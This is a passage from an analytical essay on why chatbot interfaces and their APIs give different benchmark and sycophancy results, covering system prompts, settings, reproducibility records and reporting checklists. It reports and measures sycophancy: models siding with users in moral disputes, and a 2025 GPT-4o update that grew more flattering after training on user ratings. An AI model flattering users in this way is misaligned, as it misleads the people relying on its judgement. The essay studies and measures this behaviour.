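| Reddit pairs | Verdicts that don't side with both parties | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

The average gap is 3.4 points, but it falls to about 2.3 without the Reddit pairs, which test sycophancy. Treating the nine benchmarks as a sample of benchmarks in general gives the 3.4-point average a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. A separate analysis that estimates the gap for these nine alone puts it at 3.2 points, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6.

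Every system scored higher through the API on average, with estimated gaps from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 42 had a significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons, and the API scored higher in 40 of those. In the other two, GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in ChatGPT, on HellaSwag and BBQ.

The interfaces were also less consistent than the APIs. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the APIs and 94.8% in the interfaces. It dropped most for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, from 95.9% to 77.5%. The model's accuracy on that test fell from 94% to 75%, and the size of the fall varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Something in ChatGPT evidently went wrong much more in some runs than in others,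 and a constant system prompt wouldn't readily explain that variation.

### Changes in the rankings

A buyer choosing between chatbots may care more about their order than about their scores. Wang and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For seven systems without ties,

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 56

where d is the number of places a system moves between the two rankings. On AA-Omniscience, two neighbours swap places and nothing else changes, so ρ is 1 − 2/56, or 0.96. The average over the nine tests was only 0.52.

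The rankings may be more stable than that average suggests. On GSM8K, where ρ was 0.07, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so trivial differences decide the order. Two batches of API answers might also have ranked the systems differently, and comparing such batches would show how much instability is added by switching between the API and the interface.

Some reversals are harder to dismiss. GPT 5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven systems through the API but had the third-lowest sycophancy rate in the interfaces. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

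### The comparison with a different model version

According to the paper's abstract, switching from the API to the interface can lower scores as much as downgrading by a full model version. The evidence is that GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap between the API and the interface was 5.0 points, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API.

The 5.0 is a signed average, in which a gain on one test would offset a loss on another, while the 4.5 is an average of absolute differences, which ignores their direction. An absolute average would also give 5.0 for the first comparison, because GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher through the API on all nine tests. For the second, the signed average is −1.3 rather than 4.5, because GPT 5.4 Instant scored below GPT 5.3 Instant on eight tests and 14.4 points above it on the Reddit pairs.

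Going back to the older version would have raised the average score slightly, so "downgrading" is the wrong word. The comparison also mixes settings, because the researchers turned GPT 5.4's reasoning off to compare versions and on to compare routes. The results support a weaker claim, that changing the route can move the score on a single test about as much as changing the version can. Even this claim depends partly on the WinoGrande results. Without them, GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap is 3.3 points.

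### Adding a circulated prompt to the API

The researchers then took publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems: both ChatGPT models, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Gemini in Fast mode. They prepended each prompt to otherwise identical API requests and repeated all nine tests, which gave 45 combinations of model and test.

The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the interfaces. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the remaining difference from the interfaces' 94.8% was not significant. But similar consistency doesn't require similar answers. If a model gets a question right with probability p, and its runs are independent, the chance that two runs agree is

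R = p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 when p is either 0.9 or 0.1, so an API that is usually right and an app that is usually wrong can have the same agreement.

Accuracy gives a more direct test. Wang and colleagues report that adding the prompts changed the average absolute gap between interface and API from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 gaps in their results table gives smaller figures, 3.8 without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Perhaps they averaged over single runs or questions, where noise makes absolute differences larger. By either calculation, the prompts did not bring the API's scores meaningfully closer to the interface's.

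| Over the 45 combinations | API without the prompt | API with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, signed (API minus interface) | 3.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Average gap, absolute | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Combinations with a significant gap | 25 | 22 |

With the system prompts supplied, the average signed gap between API and interface accuracy almost disappears, though the paper doesn't give this figure for the experiment. The prompts lowered API accuracy by about 3 points on average, nearly to the interfaces' level, but often not on the tests where the interfaces scored lower. GPT 5.3 Instant's score on HellaSwag fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the prompt, although ChatGPT scored 91.3%. On WinoGrande, the prompt only lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score from 94.0% to 92.6%, while the ChatGPT version scored 75%. Someone who looked only at overall averages might conclude that the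 system prompt explained most of the gap.

The HellaSwag result strongly influences these figures. Without it, the signed gap falls from 3.6 points to 1.1 and the absolute gap from 3.9 to 3.6, so the prompts may have helped a little. The absolute gap shrank in 28 of the 45 combinations and grew in 17.

### What the prompts did to sycophancy

The results on the Reddit pairs show how unpredictable the substitution was. Here they are as rates of moral sycophancy, so lower is better.

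| Model | API, no system prompt | API, circulated prompt | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

Supplying the system prompt made the API match the interface only for GPT 5.4 Thinking, whose sycophancy rate rose to within about 2 points of ChatGPT's, a difference that isn't significant. With the prompt, Gemini overshot its interface's rate by 11 points, and Sonnet's rate barely changed. The prompt made Opus less sycophantic, although its interface was more sycophantic than the API without the prompt.

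If the Opus text was an exact copy of the app's prompt, some other part of claude.ai would have to add about 20 points of sycophancy to reach the interface's rate. Alternatively, the text may have been old or incomplete, or claude.ai may have used a different version in those chats. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody outside the companies had verified the text.

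Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test a conservative diagnostic, but errors in the copied prompt can bias the result in either direction. Missing text would tend to make the prompt's effect look too small. If the copy contains instructions that the provider has since removed, or that applied only to one user, the effect can look too large, and Gemini's overshoot might be an example.

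A model could still behave differently through the API when given an exact copy of the interface's system prompt. OpenAI's chain of command gives a developer's instructions less authority than OpenAI's own, so the same text has less authority when a researcher supplies it. Many recovered prompts also describe tools. If the API request doesn't include those tools, the model receives instructions for tools it can't use.

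For these reasons, the failure to close the gap is weak evidence that system prompts don't cause it. It is much better evidence against the common shortcut of pasting a leaked prompt into an API and treating the answers as the app's, which would have given the wrong sycophancy rate for four of the five models. A fair test of the prompt's role needs a product with a known prompt. Harbour's operator could easily run one by adding the true text with its original rank. Any gap that remained would have to come from something else.

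### Nine layers between a question and an answer

Wang and colleagues list nine layers of a chat service where the interface can differ from the API. The system prompt belongs to only one of them, the provider's instructions.

| Layer | What may differ in the interface | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | The page may alter the text | Typed identical plain text |
| Account and routing | Plan, experimental group, choice of model variant | Fixed the plan and network; compared accounts |
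| User and developer context | Custom instructions, memory, earlier messages | Turned personalisation off; opened new chats |
| Provider's instructions | Hidden system prompt | Added circulated prompts to the API |
| Inference settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort | Varied them through the API |
| Serving stack | How servers group, store and schedule requests | Sent requests together; could not observe the rest |
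| Checkpoint | Different weights under a similar name | Matched names; could not verify the weights |
| Tools | Web search and other tools | Turned them off, or asked Gemini not to search |
| Output processing | Formatting, citations, filters | Reduced both answers to plain text |

One website converted long pasted questions into file attachments, so the researchers had their software enter the text without pasting it.

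They conclude that input handling, user context and tools can't have contributed to the gap, because they kept these the same on both routes. This is a little too confident about tools. Asking Gemini not to search is weaker than removing the search tool, and the tool's description may still have been in the interface's input. They also concede that they only partly controlled output processing, because a filter could change an answer before it reaches the page.

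The paper's account of user context is inconsistent. According to the methods section, every question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix, the main BBQ runs sent 200 questions one after another in a single session, with the earlier ones in the history. When the researchers repeated BBQ with a fresh conversation for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, against 84.0% in the main runs, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7%, against 93.9%. So history made little difference on BBQ, whichever description is right. They didn't repeat the check on the Reddit pairs, where a model's judgement of one side of a quarrel might lead it to judge the other side consistently.

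To test whether routing depends on the account, they ran BBQ from three accounts per provider. The Claude and Gemini accounts scored within about 1 point of each other. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a spread that chance could produce (p = 0.08). But that 3.2-point spread is larger than the 2.5-point gap between ChatGPT and the API on the same test, so I wouldn't rule out account differences for ChatGPT. Time of day and day of the week explained almost none of the variation in correctness.

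That leaves the checkpoint and the serving stack, which outsiders cannot see or set. If ChatGPT ran slightly different weights from the API endpoint of the same name, this alone could produce gaps that vary from test to test, and no system prompt would remove them.

### Changing temperature and reasoning effort

To test the effect of inference settings, the researchers ran BBQ and HellaSwag through the API on four models (GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), three times at each setting. With reasoning off, they tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.6 points for any model and test, and none of the eight comparisons was significant.

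Switching between low, medium and high reasoning effort made somewhat more difference. GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag rose from 92.1% to 94.4%, the only significant change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the same test had a wider range of 4.2 points, but they also varied more between runs. The average absolute gap between interface and API for these models and tests was 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the settings can't systematically explain this gap, because changing them raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it.

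This seems right for BBQ and HellaSwag, but those tests had small gaps to explain. The researchers chose them to limit costs and didn't vary the settings on WinoGrande or the Reddit pairs, which had the largest gaps. They also didn't test temperatures above 0.7. A higher temperature is especially unlikely to matter on a multiple-choice question with one obvious answer, but it could easily flip a close moral verdict.

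Switching reasoning off has a much larger effect than reducing it. Through the API, GPT 5.4 scored 94.0% on WinoGrande with reasoning and 85.4% without. If ChatGPT sometimes skipped reasoning, that could explain part of the low score in the interface, but not all of it, because the interface score of 75% is well below even the API score without reasoning.

### Two results for GPT-5.3

On the Reddit pairs, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in sycophancy between the interface and the API for GPT 5.3 Instant, though the interface was slightly less sycophantic. Klem and Peters found the interface more than twice as sycophantic as the API. Both studies took their pairs from the ELEPHANT benchmark and scored them by the same rule.

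| Model | Wang and colleagues: API | Interface | Klem and Peters: API | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 32.4% | 29.4% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Fast) | 14.2% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 20.9% |

Wang and colleagues had only 100 pairs, against 1,000 in the other study, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the conflict. The gaps are −3.0 and +24.2 points, which differ by about 27. Even if each of the 100 pairs had received a single answer and the two routes had used different pairs, the standard error of that difference would be

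√(6.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 6.8 points

so the two results are about four standard errors apart. (Wang and colleagues' own p-value for their 3-point gap is 0.058 in the main analysis and 0.014 in the system prompt analysis. The second would make the gap significant, in the opposite direction from Klem and Peters'.)

Wang and colleagues' rate is 12 points higher through the API and 15 points lower in the interface. A cause specific to ChatGPT's website, such as a different system prompt, would therefore explain roughly half of the disagreement.

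Wang and colleagues ran these questions on GPT-5.3 Instant between 7 and 12 May 2026, and Klem and Peters collected ChatGPT's verdicts between 7 and 18 May. ChatGPT's default model had changed on 5 May. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), paying users could still choose GPT-5.3 Instant through a settings menu, and Klem and Peters made sure to select it. Wang and colleagues' software reselected its target model before every prompt, but they don't mention the new default. If the software chose a menu entry labelled only "Instant", it may have reached GPT-5.5. That could explain a different rate in the interface, but not the different rate through the API.

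Both studies used the API name gpt-5.3-chat-latest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat* describes it as pointing to the GPT-5.3 Instant snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT" and lists no dated version, so OpenAI could have changed the weights behind the name. Klem and Peters give dates for their interface data but not for their API requests, which may have reached a different snapshot. This is less of a risk for Wang and colleagues, who sent each question by both routes at almost the same moment. The successor has the same weakness, since OpenAI will regularly update the snapshot behind that name, according to its *Chat Latest*.

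The accounts may have differed too. Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts with memory off. Klem and Peters don't state their plan, but if OpenAI applied its rule, they must have had a paid one to select GPT-5.3 after 5 May. They opened a new conversation for every prompt but don't report whether memory was off. ChatGPT can draw on past chats in a new conversation, and their past chats would have contained many accounts of other people's quarrels.

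The instructions also differed. Klem and Peters required models to answer only YTA or NTA, while Wang and colleagues' scoring software also accepted "Everyone Sucks Here". That answer doesn't count as clearing the author, so a model could also avoid a sycophantic score by blaming both parties. If this extra option had any effect, it would lower Wang and colleagues' rates, but their API rate is the higher one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are also similar in both studies, so the difference in wording can't have a large effect on every model.

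My best guess is that the two studies reached different versions or configurations of GPT-5.3, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Repeating the ChatGPT half is probably impossible now, because OpenAI planned to retire the model after three months. Klem and Peters have released their responses, though, so someone could compare the verdicts on any pairs that both studies used. If the conflict persisted on those pairs, the choice of stories couldn't explain it.

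### Reproducing an answer from a chat window

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of Harbour congratulating the candle seller, and a researcher wants to know what produced the answer. It's better to try the question in Harbour's app before using an API, because the screenshot may show a rare answer.

The researcher asks the question again in new chats, with memory and custom instructions off, and records how often the congratulation appears. If it appears in 9 of 20 chats, ten API attempts without one would suggest that the API's rate is lower, since a 45% rate would produce that result only about 0.3% of the time. If it appears in 1 of 20, the researcher would need about 59 attempts through an API with the same rate to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

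If the answer returns in the original account but never in a clean chat, the earlier conversation or the account's memories probably contributed to it. ChatGPT's temporary chat neither uses nor updates memory, so it can serve as the clean chat. ChatGPT can also show which memories or past chats it used to personalise an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Once the answer is repeatable, the researcher can try to match the app through the API, changing one thing at a time and repeating the question after each change.

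| Order | What to match | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Use the closest API name, with a date if there is one, and send requests on both routes close together |
| 2 | System prompt | Compare the best available text with no system prompt on that model |
| 3 | Settings | Turn reasoning on or off as in the app, then try several temperatures |
| 4 | Tools | Add the tools that are on in the app, one by one |
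| 5 | History | Add the earlier messages, including the chatbot's replies, and any visible memories |

The model comes first because a prompt's effect depends on it. I put the prompt before the settings because Wang and colleagues found that circulated prompts moved some scores by 25 to 30 points, while temperature and reasoning effort moved scores by at most 4, though on easier tests. Tools come later because they add their own text and may bring in web pages that change from day to day. History comes last because it is the most laborious to copy, and the clean chats have already shown whether it matters.

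The order in which changes are added affects how much credit each gets. For example, the bare API might congratulate the seller in 30% of answers, with Harbour's prompt alone raising this to 38%, web search alone leaving it at 30%, and both together raising it to 45%. Adding the prompt first credits it with 8 points of the increase and search with 7, while adding search first credits the prompt with all 15. Once the API matches the app, the researcher should therefore remove each element in turn from the full set. In this example, removing the prompt would lower the rate by 15 points and removing search would lower it by 7, which shows that the two work together.

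Sometimes nothing the tester tries makes the API match the interface. The remaining possible causes are an inaccurate copy of the prompt, a different checkpoint, hidden routing, the serving stack and output filters. More API requests won't show which is responsible, but the provider may be able to say which model and prompt were used in a particular chat.

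## Recording a study so that it can be repeated

A provider can look up the model and prompt behind a particular chat only if the researcher knows when the chat took place and on which account. Other researchers need those details, and several more, to repeat the test. Users of an app usually can't go back to an earlier configuration, so anything the researcher didn't write down at the time may be lost.

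### Two example records

These invented records are for the candle question, asked in Harbour's app and through the API of the model behind it.

| Item | Harbour's app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Website, in Firefox, from the UK | The developer's own API, with no reseller |
| Model | Menu shows "Harbour Standard"; checkpoint unknown | Requested example-model-2026-08-20; every response returned the same name |
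| Date and time | 16 November 2026, 14:05 to 15:10 UTC, with a time for each answer | Same period, with a time for each answer |
| System prompt | Unknown | No system message sent; token count gives no sign of inserted text |
| Account | Free plan, opened the day before | Ordinary developer account |
| Memory and custom instructions | Memory off, instructions box empty | None; each request held one message |
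| Tools | Web search off, no others visible | None attached |
| Sampling settings | Not shown | Temperature 1, top-p 1, reasoning off |
| User message | "I'm quitting my job next month to sell candles online. Is that a good idea?" | Same text |
| Runs | 20 new chats, including 1 error message | 20 separate requests, no errors |
| Transcripts | 20 full texts, plus screenshots of the menu and settings | 20 complete requests and responses |

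Researchers should never leave the system prompt entry blank, because a reader could take a blank to mean that there was no prompt. The entry should distinguish between "unknown", "no system message sent" and "empty system message sent". If the researcher sent a prompt, the exact text belongs in a separate file, since copying it into a paper can change its spacing.

A model may not use the sampling settings a researcher requests. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose money. They requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but two of the OpenAI models accept only 1.0, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 also lists a fixed value. OpenRouter, the gateway they used, doesn't report the temperature applied. Recording only "temperature 0.5" could therefore have been wrong for three of the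 ten models. OpenRouter also doesn't offer fixed snapshots, so they identified each model by its OpenRouter name and the date.

The same study shows why it's worth keeping raw answers. The researchers' software took the last number in a chat model's reply as its rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave the rating first and then explained it, so the software recorded a later number. Because the researchers had stored these replies, they could correct the ratings without running the model again. They hadn't kept replies that yielded no usable value, and 72 results are missing for this reason or because a request failed. In a study of sycophancy, unusable replies might include refusals, which a later researcher could want to count.

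### A prompt edit and a rollback in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of changes.

| Period | Model in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier GPT-4o | Before the edit |
| 24 to 25 April | Earlier or updated, as the rollout proceeded | Before the edit |
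| 25 April to late on Sunday 27 April | Updated GPT-4o | Before the edit |
| Late on 27 April to some time on 28 April | Updated GPT-4o | Edited to reduce the harm |
| The next 24 hours or so | Updated or earlier, as the rollback proceeded | Not stated |
| After the rollback | Earlier GPT-4o | Not stated |

A paper that reported only "GPT-4o, April 2025" could be describing any of these. Even a calendar date might not be enough, because OpenAI says it edited the prompt "late Sunday night" without naming a time zone. If OpenAI meant 11 p.m. in California, the edit happened at 6 a.m. on Monday in UTC.

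A researcher who had saved answers that week with exact times could have learned something about the prompt's effect. Answers from Saturday and from early Monday, before the rollback began, came from the updated model under different prompts, so if nothing else changed, a difference between them would be due to the edit. Comparing Saturday with Wednesday would have mixed any effect of the edit with the effect of replacing the model. OpenAI doesn't report how much the edit achieved on its own.

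OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Editing the prompt was a quick way to limit the damage, since OpenAI couldn't replace the model's weights as fast. The plans in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, included further changes to both training and system prompts.

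Outsiders had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates. But it also tries candidate models on a small number of users before launch, so two accounts can get different models on the same day. Recording the account as well as the time at least lets the provider check which model was used.

A long access period can leave the same uncertainty in an API study. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports using "chatgpt-4o-latest, March 27, 2025 snapshot" between March and June 2025. That is more precise than the description in most papers, but OpenAI offered this API name for testing the model ChatGPT was using at the time, and the period includes the April update and rollback. The entry therefore doesn't establish that every request reached the March version. This may have had little effect on the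 study, because two of the researchers compared the outputs with explanations written by experts before showing them to participants, but a date for each output would have reduced the uncertainty.

### Changes over longer periods

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added Markdown around the code. These figures do not describe current models, but the code result shows that a large change in a score can come from formatting rather than from a loss of ability.

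That study compared two known versions. Later work found drift under a single, undated name. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, saw a reversal at one API endpoint within two months. Suppose Harbour's operator changes something halfway through a study, and the rate of flattery rises from 30% in the first 100 answers to 60% in the next 100. The overall rate of 45% describes neither version. If the researcher has recorded the time of each answer, they can plot the rate by day and analyse the two periods separately.

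Providers also withdraw models. Marks and Vollberg ran the base version of Llama 3.1 405B in February 2026 with a prompt that lacked some spaces and didn't state the odds of winning. By June, when they ran the other models with a corrected prompt, the provider had withdrawn the base model. Meta has released its weights, so someone with enough hardware could still repeat the test, but nobody outside its developer could do that for a closed model.

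### Comparing two dated Claude prompts

Anthropic lists several dated system prompts for some of its models, so researchers can compare a model's prompt before and after a change. According to Willison, the company added a passage about rude users to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt on 19 November 2025. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it doesn't need to apologise to someone who is unnecessarily insulting and that it "can insist on kindness and dignity".

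A researcher can find such changes by saving both entries as plain text and running a diff program, which marks every added or deleted line. Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's whole archive into a file for each model and model family, then store the files in git, a version-tracking tool, with made-up dates that put them in order. He could then read the changes between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on GitHub.

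The November addition suggests that Sonnet 4.5 on claude.ai may have apologised less to insulting users afterwards, but comparing the two prompts can't confirm this. Sonnet 4.5 may already have behaved that way because of its training, or it may not have followed the new passage. Anthropic could also have changed something it doesn't publish, such as the tool instructions, on the same day. To measure the effect of the passage, a researcher would have to run both prompts on the same checkpoint through the API.

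Differences between two models' prompts are harder to interpret. If an instruction in the Opus 4.6 prompt is missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic may have stopped wanting the behaviour, or the newer model may do it without being told, and the diff would look the same either way.

### What reporting checklists require

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is the checklist that covers these items most fully. It is meant for studies in behavioural and social science, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in June 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Under item B.2, on model access, researchers state whether they used an API, a web interface or a local copy, and whether they sent separate prompts or held a continuing conversation. The checklist's explanation is that "different access modes may influence responses", for example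 through differences in routing. On their completed form, Marks and Vollberg answered B.2 by giving the gateway and software version and stating that every request was separate.

Other items cover the exact model version and date of access (B.1), sampling settings and number of runs (B.3), web search and other tools (B.4), memory (B.5), the exact prompts (C.1) and system-wide instructions (C.2).

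Item C.2 has a weakness when used for tests of consumer interfaces. It calls for system-wide instructions "if any", with the explanation that these are often not visible but "can be accessed through the API". But an API doesn't show researchers the app's system prompt. Someone who tested ChatGPT's website could follow the explanation and write "none" when the right answer is "unknown". The checklist also has no item for the account's plan, and conversation transcripts are optional.

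The main guideline for studies of health advice from chatbots is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. Its developers consulted 531 people in a Delphi process, which seeks agreement over repeated rounds of questions, and then settled on 12 items with a panel of 48 experts (Huo, 2025). Six medical journals published it at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of vitamin D advice, lists model identifiers, query strategy and the archiving of responses among the things CHART emphasises.

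Studies that follow CHART can produce quite good interface records. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* tested five chatbots on hand, foot and mouth disease. Before collecting any answers, the researchers recorded the provider, displayed model name, access route, plan and query dates. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* limits its conclusions to what the public interfaces returned in a stated period, which is about as much as an interface test can support, and warns against treating the results as permanent rankings of the underlying weights.

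*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends that political and social scientists report the mode of access, dates and prompts, along with any significant attempts with other models, prompts or settings. Those other attempts matter because a researcher who tries ten system prompts and reports only the one with the largest effect will probably overstate that effect.

### How many studies comply

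Two reviews counted what published medical studies had reported. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) covered 137 papers found in October 2023. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covered 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024.

| Reported in the paper | Health advice studies | Radiology studies |
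|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 0.7% | 27.6% |
| Date of the queries | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Whether the study used an API | Not counted | 25.2% |
| Full prompts | 67.9% | 41.1% |
| Number of queries or attempts | 35.0% | 22.8% |
| Temperature (radiology: or a similar setting) | 1.5% | 16.7% |
| Full chatbot responses | 47.4% | Not counted |

The 0.7% is a single paper. Another 59 papers gave the model number, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which the reviewers didn't count as a full version.

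The radiology review doesn't give the share of papers that reported the version, date, API use and full prompts together. It can't be above 25.2%, the lowest of the four rates. If the items were independent, it would be

0.276 × 0.358 × 0.252 × 0.411 ≈ 0.010

or two or three papers out of 246. The true number is probably higher, because authors who are careful about one item tend to be careful about others.

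Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when a medical checklist called TRIPOD-LLM appeared. The share of papers reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and reporting of other details about the model and its settings didn't change significantly. This is a weak test of the checklist, because the later period lasted only five months and many of those papers must have been written before the checklist appeared. Both reviews cover only papers from before CHART and GUIDE-LLM appeared, so they can't show how well researchers comply now.

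Neither review counted system prompts separately. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* did, but for only eight studies. One reported the system prompt, and none gave its prompts in full.

### Limits on testing through an app

An interface test can be hard to repeat even with a careful record, because terms of service may forbid automated collection. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, barred users from extracting output automatically. Researchers can paste messages by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues' assistants did, but their 28 website conversations of 20 turns each required 560 messages.

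Rate limits make large samples slow to collect. In the earlier calculation, a margin of 5 points required 760 answers per side. If a plan allows 40 messages every three hours, collecting 760 answers from one account would take at least 54 hours, working day and night. Such a sample, started on the afternoon of Sunday 27 April 2025, would have included answers from before OpenAI's prompt edit, after the edit and during the rollback. Using ten accounts would cut the time to about three hours but could introduce differences between accounts. A service may also switch a user to a smaller model at the limit, so the displayed model name is worth saving with every answer.

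### Proposals for research access

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. This would help with the ban on automation, but it wouldn't help researchers identify which prompt or checkpoint they had tested.

A provider could supply part of that information by attaching a configuration code to every answer and changing the code whenever the model, system prompt or settings changed. Researchers could then separate results from before and after a change without seeing any secret text. The code for the prompt could be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character does. If the provider later released the prompt, anyone could check it against the original hash. The provider would have to compute the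 hash before filling in details such as the date, or almost every chat would have a different code. Outsiders would still have to trust that the provider had used the hashed prompt.

A provider could offer approved researchers an API endpoint that runs the app's current configuration and lets them remove the system prompt. They could then measure the prompt's effect on the deployed model without reading the prompt. Some might still extract it, so a provider that wants to keep it secret would have reason to restrict access. The provider would also know which requests came from researchers and could treat them differently. Researchers could check for this by comparing the endpoint's answers with those from ordinary accounts in a two-sample test, although the test might miss a small difference.

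The configuration code seems the better place to start. It would take little effort to provide, reveal almost nothing about the prompt, and be available to everyone who uses the app, including people who don't yet know they will need to report an answer.
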